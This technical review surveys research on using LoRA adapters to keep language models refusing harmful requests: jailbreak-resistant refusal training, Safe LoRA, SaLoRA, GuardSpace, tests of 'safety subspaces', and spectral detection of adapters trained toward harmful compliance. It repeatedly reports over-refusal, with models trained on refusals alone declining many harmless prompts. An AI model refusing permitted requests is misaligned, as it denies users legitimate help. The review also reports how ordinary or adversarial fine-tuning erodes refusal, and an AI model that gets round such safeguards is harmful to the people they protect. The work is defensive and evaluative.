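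Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used LoRA for training meant to keep models refusing even when a jailbreak suppresses the direction that normally triggers refusal. Their method finds such a direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for another direction, blocks both, and trains the model again, continuing this way for ten rounds.

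They compared full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with rank-128 LoRA on every linear layer, which trains about 5% of the parameters. With LoRA, the success rate of four jailbreak attacks and accuracy on general benchmarks were both within about 0.6 percentage points of the full fine-tuning results. Unlike Xue and Mirzasoleiman, they used a much higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, 0.00005 against 0.000003.

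LoRA also led to less over-refusal. The share of harmless prompts that the models answered rose from 95.2% to 97.2% for Llama and from 86.1% to 94.4% for Gemma. These figures are averages over two sets of prompts, one of which has only 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. The Llama gain could come from about two of those 50 prompts. The Gemma gain requires about seven, which is more convincing but still a small number. Coalson and Hong suggest only that training fewer parameters may limit side effects.

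Even full fine-tuning did little harm to general ability in Coalson and Hong's experiments, lowering Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 61.2% to 61.0%. The training data are probably much of the reason. Coalson and Hong used 4,700 harmless prompts alongside 5,000 harmful ones, and for most models they penalized any departure from the original model's word probabilities on the harmless prompts.

They also varied the strength of that penalty on Gemma-2-2B. Without it, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts, compared with up to 94.5% with it. Its accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed, at 60.0% and 60.5%. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too often but left most of its measured knowledge intact, as one would expect if part of the safety tax is really over-refusal.

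Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models, and their general benchmarks do not require long chains of reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's only baseline for LoRA was full fine-tuning on refusals alone. Fully fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on a mixture of refusals and harmless prompts, at a tuned learning rate, would show how much of the safety tax is left for LoRA to remove.

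## Keeping safety and capability updates in separate directions

The experiments so far tested whether a model could still reason after it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers often face the reverse problem, in which a model that already refuses harmful requests does so less often after they train it on mathematics or summarization. This can happen even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

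One remedy is to restrict the adapter to weight changes in directions that do not affect refusal. This works only if such directions exist and can be found.

### How harmless training weakens refusal

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models with LoRA on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no deliberately harmful content. Before training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to their test set of harmful requests. After one pass through Alpaca, it answered 23.7% of them harmfully with a rank-16 adapter and 31.7% with a rank-32 adapter. The other three models gave slightly fewer harmful answers with the rank-32 adapter than with the rank-16 one, so lowering the rank did not reliably protect safety.

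The training data mattered more. When Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on commonsense questions instead, the harmful rate at rank 16 was only 7.8%.

The way a linear layer learns suggests a reason. Suppose a harmless training example gives the layer an input x, and e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηexᵀ. For an input x_h from a harmful prompt, the layer's output then changes by

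−ηe(x · x_h).

This is zero only if x and x_h are orthogonal (or e is zero). Two prompts in the same chat format and language will nearly always overlap, so training on one changes how the model responds to the other. This also happens with LoRA, where the overlap that matters on the first step is (Ax) · (Ax_h), the dot product of the two inputs after A has compressed them. Li and colleagues prove a related result, assuming that harmless prompts also activate the weights responsible for safety.

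They also trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the original model's internal activity to distinguish harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless material. When they applied the probes to LoRA-trained models, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. They conclude that the model no longer refuses because the features that used to trigger refusal have changed.

That is plausible, but a probe also fails if the two kinds of prompt remain just as distinguishable along a different direction. Training new probes on the fine-tuned model would show whether it still distinguishes them.

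### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) corrects the adapter after training, without any safety data. It requires only the weights of a published base model and the published chat model made from it. It works on each adapted matrix separately.

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the chat model's to get V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. This difference contains everything the developer changed to turn a text predictor into an assistant, including refusal.
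2. Build a matrix C from V that maps updates towards V's output directions.
3. Compare the trained update ΔW with CΔW using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

The idea is that an update pointing away from the alignment difference is likely to have damaged alignment. The corrected update CBA can be written as (CB)A, so it is still a LoRA adapter of the same rank.

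The experiments put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the attack success rate was the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase. The table below shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with a harmfulness score of 1.058 and an attack success rate of 3.0%. The task score in the two summarization rows is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. In the other rows, it is a general conversation score out of 10.

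| Training data | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Harmfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.54 → 6.34 | 4.66 → 1.055 | 95.8% → 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 50.7% → 49.8% | 2.63 → 1.30 | 45.5% → 8.8% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 49.6% → 51.0% | 1.27 → 1.06 | 9.7% → 3.9% |
| Alpaca | 5.06 → 5.62 | 2.25 → 1.09 | 86.7% → 6.7% |

The two safety measures give different estimates of how much damage fine-tuning on Alpaca does. With plain LoRA, 86.7% of the model's answers contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.25, so many of those answers must have been fairly innocuous.

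On summarization, the method restored most of the safety with almost no loss in task performance. At τ = 0.35, it changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its adapted matrices, and its harmfulness on the mixed data fell from 1.65 to 1.27. A simpler defence that added ten safety examples to the training data did slightly better, at 1.24, with about the same summarization score.

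It is less clear that the method works by preserving a safe direction. A true projector onto V's output directions is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is square and has full rank, as the difference between two fully trained matrices usually does, this formula gives the identity matrix, and the "projection" leaves every update unchanged. But Ĉ changed the results in the experiments, so it was not the identity as computed, perhaps because V was close to singular.

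Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is not a projector, because it also rescales the update. For a square matrix, the average factor by which C scales its directions is the root-mean-square entry of V, which is the typical change in a single weight between the base and chat models. If that change is 0.001, C shrinks an update to about a thousandth of its size on average, though less along V's largest directions. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on size, so step 3 can't detect the shrinkage.

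Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by disabling the adapter in the matrices it selects. The first row of the table fits this explanation. When the method changed every matrix, the model returned almost exactly to its original harmfulness, attack success rate and conversation score (6.34 against 6.31), as it would if the adapter were deleted. The explanation could be tested on the summarization model by deleting the adapter from the same seven matrices and checking whether the result differs from Safe LoRA's.

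### SaLoRA

Li and colleagues wanted a method that works during training and doesn't need the base model, which some developers never publish. They derive the protected directions from the model's own activity on about 300 harmful prompts paired with safe responses.

For each adapted matrix W, they collect the inputs X_h that these texts produce and compute the outputs WX_h. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which the outputs are largest. The first 32 become the columns of a matrix U, and the matrix

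C = I − UUᵀ

removes whatever part of a vector lies along them. If U held the single direction (1, 0), for example, C would turn an output of (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8).

During training, the layer adds CBAx to its output instead of BAx. C stays fixed while B and A are updated, so no training step can make the adapter write into the protected directions. After training, C can be multiplied into B.

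SaLoRA does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA. It removes the part of an update that lies along its safety directions, whereas Safe LoRA keeps the part that lies along its alignment directions. Both methods could be sensible only because Safe LoRA derives its directions from a change in weights, while SaLoRA derives them from the model's activations on harmful prompts.

The next table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after rank-16 training on Alpaca.

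| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA did much better than Safe LoRA in all four models. The test prompts came from AdvBench, as did the prompts for U, but the two sets didn't overlap. Li and colleagues also tried an attack that appends an optimized string to each request, and found that the SaLoRA version of Llama-3.1 resisted it about as well as the original model.

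Mistral was safer after fine-tuning than before. Preserving its existing features does not explain this improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features, which left the protected ones relatively stronger.

On eight commonsense benchmarks, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.9% with rank-16 SaLoRA, with a harmful rate of 0.0%, and 59.2% with LoRA, with a harmful rate of 7.8%. The projection restricts what the adapter can learn, so it probably isn't the reason for the higher accuracy. SaLoRA also initializes B and A using examples from the new task, and without that step it did worse than plain LoRA. The projection therefore seems to lower accuracy, but by less than the initialization raises it. HellaSwag alone accounts for over half of the average gain at rank 16 and all of it at rank 32.

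C also does not guarantee that refusal stays unchanged. The adapter can still respond to harmful prompts, provided that it writes only into the 4,064 of a layer's 4,096 output directions that lie outside U. Later layers mix all of these directions, so a change outside U in one layer can still affect refusal.

### Null spaces, gradients and penalties

The projector can instead go on the input side of the adapter. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) run harmful prompts through the model and collect each layer's inputs X. They build a projector P onto the null space, the set of directions orthogonal to all of these inputs, and use BAP as the update. Since PX = 0, the update adds nothing to the layer's output for any of these prompts.

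This guarantee holds across all the adapted layers. If the first adapted layer's output is unchanged, the second layer's input is unchanged too, and so on. For those prompts, the model's whole computation stays the same however B and A are trained.

The guarantee requires an exact null space. A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, and may then leave few or no directions completely unused. In that case, a practical version must treat some slightly used directions as unused, which makes the guarantee approximate.

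The method, which Zhang and colleagues call GuardSpace, also starts the adapter from the components of W that contribute least to the model's activity on harmful prompts. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with unsafe examples making up 10% of the data, and then removed each part of the method in turn.

| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
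| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special initialization only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the protection, and the initialization provides most of the accuracy gain. The evidence for projection is better here than in the SaLoRA results, because adding the projector without changing the initialization lowers harmful answers from 52.0% to 3.6% and barely affects accuracy. The protection also held when a fifth of the data was unsafe, with 2.4% harmful answers compared with 60.0% for plain LoRA.

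When P was built from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 4% to 6% when it was built from more than 220. A larger sample covers more kinds of harm, but it also shrinks the null space and so restricts the adapter more. Comparing P with a random projector that allows equally few directions would show how much of the protection comes from restriction alone.

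Zhang and colleagues also retested Safe LoRA, which left 36.0% of answers harmful on the same mixture. On mathematics data without unsafe examples, Safe LoRA and plain LoRA both had 8.8% harmful answers and 24.6% accuracy. The scores would match if no matrix fell below the similarity threshold.

Orthogonal gradient projection applies a similar constraint to each training step. If the columns of U are orthonormal and span the gradients of the loss on some protected examples, then the new task's gradient g becomes

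g′ = g − UUᵀg.

A small enough step along −g′ leaves the loss on the protected examples unchanged, to a first approximation. The approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move, so U needs to be updated periodically. Adam can also turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions, because it rescales each parameter separately. Reversing the roles, so that capability examples supply U while the model trains on refusals, might reduce the safety tax.

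A softer option is to penalize movement along harmful directions instead of forbidding it. AsFT, one of GuardSpace's competitors, does this for directions it identifies as harmful, and on the GSM8K mixture 14.4% of answers were still harmful. AlignGuard-LoRA, another 2025 method, bases its penalties on Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. It also penalizes overlap between the safety-related and task-related parts of the update. With a penalty, the optimizer can still move in a protected direction if the task benefit is large enough. This helps when the estimate of that direction is poor, but the update isn't guaranteed to avoid it. Freezing whole layers is cruder than any of these methods because it blocks every direction in some matrices and none in the others.

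### Testing for a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind Safe LoRA and related methods. As in Safe LoRA, they subtracted the base weights from the chat weights, here for Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They then ranked the output directions of the difference by singular value and took the top k as the candidate safety subspace.

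They fully fine-tuned each chat model twice, without LoRA, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples. With U_k holding the candidate directions, they could split each resulting update Δ into two parts:

- the parallel part, U_kU_kᵀΔ, which lies inside the candidate subspace
- the orthogonal part, Δ − U_kU_kᵀΔ, which lies outside it.

Adding one part of an update back to the chat model shows its effect. If the subspace affected only safety, the parallel part of the harmful update should cause most of the harm, and the parallel part of the mathematics update should barely improve mathematics. Removing the subspace from a mixed update should then eliminate the harm without lowering accuracy.

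If accuracy and harmfulness instead rise and fall together, the projection only controls how much of the training is kept. A user can already control that with a multiplier such as λ.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared potent subspaces with two random controls. One used k singular vectors chosen at random from the same decomposition, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

The table shows the parallel test with half of the directions kept and the random matrix as the control. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after mathematics training. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 after harmful training.

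| Model | Accuracy: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update | Harmfulness: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
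| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

In every model, the top directions contributed more than random ones to both mathematical performance and harmful behaviour. Projecting an update onto any of the three kinds of subspace preserved about the same fraction of its squared size, so the top directions did not contain a larger share of the updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whatever its purpose.

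They go further and say that the top directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally, which the results don't quite support. In Llama-2 7B, the top half produced 60% of the full gain in accuracy and 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, while the random half produced 50% and 25%. By this comparison, the top directions amplified harmfulness more than mathematical accuracy in four of the five models, with no clear difference in Llama-3.2 1B. This isn't strong evidence, because the accuracies are rounded to two decimal places and some of the gains are small. But some directions may still matter more for refusal than for arithmetic, even if they affect both.

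For the orthogonal test, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the top k directions from the update. They report that accuracy and harmfulness fell together, and that accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. The tables are hard to interpret because their captions describe parallel projections and their scores rise with k, although removing more of an update should lower them.

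At the halfway point, where half of the directions remain under either interpretation, neither model shows selective removal of harm. Llama-2 7B scored 0.25 for accuracy and 2.15 for harmfulness, the same as with the random matrix. Qwen-2.5 1.5B scored 0.52 for accuracy and 1.79 for harmfulness, compared with 0.52 and 1.68 with the random matrix.

Chat training teaches much besides safety, so the chat weights may be poorly suited to isolating it. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also trained base models only on safe responses, repeated the tests with those weight differences, and report the same pattern. However, the resulting models were still not very safe. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official chat model scored 1.74. These updates are therefore a weak test of whether safety has its own subspace.

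### Overlap between updates

The best safety subspace might lie somewhere other than among the top directions of the chat update. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for it by comparing updates directly. For each update, they kept enough leading directions to account for a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the k₁ and k₂ directions kept from two updates, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

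The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Random sets of k₁ and k₂ directions in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so 400 and 200 random directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 0.10.

Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions. If safety had its own subspace, the two updates should overlap strongly, because the overlap measure ignores sign. All the pairs overlapped more than random sets would, but the strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. In the appendices, the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair at any layer in any of the five models.

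Some of this may reflect how the updates were made. The mathematics and harmful updates used the same starting chat model, optimizer and training settings, whereas a company produced the alignment update in a much larger training run. The shared setup would make the first two updates more alike regardless of what the model learned from each.

The confound doesn't explain the results for the safety-trained models, though. In those experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues ran all the training themselves, and the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. The safe and harmful responses came from the same dataset, which should have made those two updates more similar.

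Other appendices report that projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, did not separate safety from mathematics in any of them. A Llama-3.2 1B model made safe with DPO gave the same results as the other models. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores barely changed under projection, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between about 3% and 6%, so the changes in harmfulness weren't due to a general loss of ability or to the models refusing everything.

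Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the models' internal activity. The activity from two collections of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less than the activity from harmful prompts and mathematics problems. A direction could still distinguish harmful prompts, because the overlap measure concentrates on the directions with the most activity. Two kinds of prompt can share nearly all of those directions and still differ consistently along one with little activity. They accept that adding or removing a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the stronger idea of a stable subspace that contains only safety.

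### An orthogonal safety update

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three instruction-following models to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on that data plus 12,000 general examples.

The table shows the success rate of jailbreaks from one benchmark, WildJailbreak, and scores on a knowledge test (MMLU) and a mathematics test (MATH-500).

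| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
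| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.0% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.2% | 53.4 | 12.6 |

LoRA gave the best compromise in all three models. This result agrees with the rank-1 results of Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and extends them to jailbreaks and to models without reasoning training. The MMLU scores of 9.3 and 6.3 are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Mou and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless instructions, so a good part of the apparent loss of knowledge was over-refusal.

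To explain LoRA's success, they compared the eight leading input directions of each update with those of the original weights. The largest cosine between any pair was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

LoRA's overlap of less than 0.1 is not far from what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Eight directions from each update make 64 pairs, and the largest cosine among them would usually be around 0.04. Across a couple of hundred matrices, the largest would be about 0.06.

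The overlap between a LoRA update and the model's leading directions might be close to chance because the input directions of BA always lie in the space spanned by the rows of A, and those rows start out random. If A moves only a little during training, the update stays roughly orthogonal to the leading directions, regardless of the training data. Full fine-tuning has no random bottleneck, so its updates follow the inputs the model receives.

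Mou and colleagues have some evidence that the data matters. Their LoRA adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than their safety adapter did, and damaged general performance more. That counts against initialization as the whole explanation, although it could also mean that A moved further for those tasks. An untrained A would be a useful baseline.

The comparison also covers only eight directions per matrix. A full-rank 4,096-dimensional weight matrix uses every input direction to some extent, so no update can be orthogonal to all the directions it uses. An update that avoids the leading directions, as the one Hu and colleagues examined in GPT-3 largely did, can still alter something the model needs.

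The measurements of the models' internal activity are more direct evidence of selectivity, and they don't depend on any claim about orthogonal subspaces. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA changed this activity less on ordinary instructions and more on jailbreaks, as one would hope, even though its weight changes were larger in most layers.

### What an adapter's spectrum reveals

If safety training changes the weights in a recognizable way, inspecting an adapter should reveal what it was trained for. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tests this on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were trained with ordinary SFT on good responses. Fourteen were trained with DPO using reversed preferences, eight to prefer harmful responses and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Most of the rest were made by writing steering vectors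 directly into the weights.

Paul summarized each adapter by the size and spread of its singular values and by the angle between its leading directions and those of an average ordinary adapter. A simple classifier then separated harmful-preference adapters from unhelpful-preference ones perfectly. Update size could not separate them because it was similar for both objectives. In a separate analysis of the complete weight changes, the direction with the most variation also separated the two objectives and was uncorrelated with training length.

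The geometry was also somewhat related to behaviour. The harmful-preference adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

The sample is very small, with only five adapters in the test set for the hardest comparison. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and used just 200 training examples per objective. Adapters with the same objective differed mainly in training length, so the classifier may have recognized a particular dataset more than an objective. Training adapters on fresh examples with new seeds would distinguish these explanations.

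The classifier also failed on adapters made from steering vectors. It ranked all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, so it had not learned a general sign of damaged safety.

A classifier can perfectly distinguish two objectives even when their update directions overlap, so its accuracy does not show that a projection can remove one direction without removing much of the other update. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are easy to tell apart, but their cosine is 0.8, so removing the first direction from the second update removes 64% of its squared size.

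### One dataset's directions, or safety's own

These studies use "safety subspace" or similar terms for different objects.

| Study | Source of the directions | Side of the matrix | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Chat weights minus base weights | Output | Keep selected updates inside |
| SaLoRA | Activity on about 300 harmful prompts | Output | Keep the adapter outside |
| GuardSpace | Activity on a few hundred harmful prompts | Input | Keep the adapter outside |
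| Ponkshe and colleagues | Chat or safety-trained weights minus base weights | Output | Test both inside and outside |
| Mou and colleagues | Original weights and refusal updates | Input | Measure overlap |

The tests by Ponkshe and colleagues are most relevant to Safe LoRA, since both derive their directions from the difference between chat and base weights. Those directions affect mathematics as well as safety, so Safe LoRA's stated rationale looks weak, regardless of its practical results. Ponkshe and colleagues also extend the criticism to SaLoRA, but they did not test directions built from activity on harmful prompts or any input-side projections.

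SaLoRA and GuardSpace can also succeed without a subspace used only for safety. They need only protect a set of directions that covers most of the layer's activity on harmful prompts, while leaving enough other directions to learn the new task. The protected directions may also be used for mathematics, but this is not a problem if the adapter can learn mathematics in the remaining ones. A layer with thousands of dimensions often has enough of these.

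This is also compatible with the findings of Mou and colleagues, who show that LoRA can teach refusal without much disturbance to a model's leading directions. That makes such an update useful, but their overlap measure does not compare it with updates for mathematics or programming, so it can't establish that the directions are specific to safety. Some researchers impose a different constraint, making two adapters orthogonal to each other before merging them.

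GuardSpace provides some evidence that a usable set of directions can extend beyond one dataset. Zhang and colleagues built the projector from three different collections of prompts and from a mixture of them, and each version beat AsFT on unseen malicious prompts. But the capability side of the test was easy, because the new tasks (school mathematics, classifying news articles and judging whether film reviews were positive) had little in common with requests for help with a crime.

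A projector that blocks changes on harmful inputs also blocks them on any harmless input that lies in the same directions. Toxicology or network security would therefore be a much harder test, because legitimate questions in those fields share most of their vocabulary with dangerous ones. If the null-space method can separate safety from capability in such a field, the adapter should learn it about as well as plain LoRA does.

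## Preference tuning confined to one third of the layers

A developer can leave whole layers unchanged instead of searching within each layer for directions to protect. This would separate objectives if different layers did different jobs. For example, an adapter on the layers that handle facts could make a model more accurate without affecting its grammar.

The two versions of *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) reach very different conclusions about this idea. In the first, published in October 2025, Dong and Zhang claimed to have found such a division of labour. Chen joined them for the 2026 revision, which has much better controls and no longer makes that claim.

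### The 2025 version

Earlier studies had suggested that a transformer's early layers mostly capture grammar and its later layers meaning. Dong and Zhang therefore split the layers into three equal blocks, assigning the lower third to fluency, the middle third to logic and the upper third to factual accuracy. They trained one block at a time with DPO, using LoRA, and compared each resulting model with one trained with DPO on every layer.

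The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, both already trained to follow instructions. The preference data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between pairs of assistant responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, then compared the trained models' answers to about 500 prompts per model. The net win rate is the share of comparisons a model won minus the share it lost, so 0 means it won and lost equally often.

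| Comparison | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third against all layers | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Middle third against all layers | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Upper third against all layers | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| All layers against the original model | +0.62 | −0.12 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

Dong and Zhang's results do not clearly support their conclusion that training the lower layers improves fluency, while training the upper layers improves factuality and coherence. Training any third of the layers mainly improved fluency, and the lower third improved it least. The middle third, which was supposed to handle logic, was the only one that lost more coherence comparisons than it won. The upper third did best on all four measures, which suggests a generally better adapter rather than one specialized in facts.

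Even the upper third's lead is uncertain outside fluency. Its coherence score was 0.07 higher than the lower third's, but the margin of error on that gap is about 0.08 if the two comparisons are independent. Its advantages over all-layer training in coherence and factuality were clear only for Qwen1.5. For Llama, they were 0.05 in coherence and 0.02 in factuality, and both confidence intervals included zero.

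The fluency scores are also odd because the first model beat the second by 0.52 to 0.63 in all four rows. If these scores are right, all-layer DPO made an instruction-trained model far more fluent, and restricting DPO to any third of the layers made it far more fluent still. A judge biased towards the first answer would produce the same pattern if the answers always appeared in the same order.

Dong and Zhang also claimed that training only the lower or upper third avoids an "alignment tax", meaning the loss of coherence in the table's last row. However, testing this claim requires a direct comparison with the original model, and they compared the blocks only with all-layer DPO. The lower third beat all-layer DPO by only 0.03, and all-layer DPO had lost to the original by 0.12, so the lower third could easily have been less coherent than the original too.

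### The revised experiment

An audit of the earlier adapters found a fault in how the software separated prompts from responses. DPO needs the probability of each response given its prompt, so the software must locate exactly where the prompt ends. A tokenizer can merge characters from the end of the prompt and the start of the response into one token, which puts the boundary in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues corrected this and excluded the older adapters from their main comparisons.

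Chen and colleagues trained new rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs and three random seeds. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, with the MLPs frozen. The researchers then measured the DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts.

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]),

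where π is the probability under the trained model, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.6931. Any lower value means that the model has moved towards the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones.

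Chen and colleagues slid a window of fixed width through the layers, testing eight positions per model rather than only the three thirds. For Qwen, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the loss was 0.6919 with adapters on layers 0–8, fell to 0.6753 on layers 13–21, and rose to 0.6854 on layers 19–27. For Llama, which has 32 layers, the loss was 0.6699 on layers 0–10, 0.6559 on layers 6–16, and 0.6817 on layers 21–31. Adapters on the upper third, which had looked best in 2025, learned little in either model.

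The best window was somewhat above the middle of Qwen and somewhat below the middle of Llama. The exact middle third of Llama, layers 11–21, was clearly worse than the best window. Chen and colleagues then selected one window per model by a rule they fixed before generating any answers. They took the window nearest the middle among those with a loss statistically close to the lowest. This gave layers 10–18 for Qwen, which are its middle third, and layers 9–19 for Llama. The selected windows are therefore central partly because of this rule.

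Other research also suggests that the middle layers are a good place to train, but not that they control one behaviour and not others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal adapters worked best in the middle layers. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, transferred activations between base and preference-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and found that the middle layers largely determined whether the model favoured the preferred response. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a 10.2% gain on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark from SFT on only the layers between 20% and 80% of the way up the model, compared with SFT on all layers.

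### The matched-capacity control

An adapter on a third of the layers has about a third as many parameters as one of the same rank on every layer. Chen and colleagues therefore added a matched-capacity control, an adapter that covers every layer but has only as many parameters as the smaller one.

Since the corresponding matrices have the same shape in every layer, two adapters have the same number of parameters if their ranks add up to the same total across layers. In Qwen, the middle adapter covers nine layers at rank 16, for a total of 144. The matched adapter covers all 28 layers, with rank 5 in 24 of them and rank 6 in the other four, which also totals 144. In Llama, the middle adapter covers eleven layers at rank 16, and the matched adapter has rank 5 in 16 layers and rank 6 in the other 16, so both total 176.

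The table gives the average results over the three seeds. Drift estimates how far the model's probabilities on the preferred responses moved from the reference model's.

| Model and placement | Trainable parameters | Held-out loss | Improvement on 0.6931 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle third (also the selected window) | 3.24 million | 0.6769 | 0.0162 | 0.006 |
| Qwen, matched | 3.24 million | 0.6856 | 0.0076 | 0.003 |
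| Qwen, all layers at rank 16 | 10.09 million | 0.6742 | 0.0190 | 0.009 |
| Llama, middle third | 4.69 million | 0.6627 | 0.0305 | 0.020 |
| Llama, matched | 4.69 million | 0.6684 | 0.0248 | 0.020 |
| Llama, selected window | 4.69 million | 0.6582 | 0.0350 | 0.030 |
| Llama, all layers at rank 16 | 13.63 million | 0.6546 | 0.0386 | 0.060 |

The middle adapter had a lower loss than the matched adapter in both models. The difference was 0.0086 for Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.0078 to 0.0095) and 0.0057 for Llama (0.0006 to 0.0109). The middle adapter improved on the untrained loss by about twice as much as the matched adapter in Qwen and by about a quarter more in Llama.

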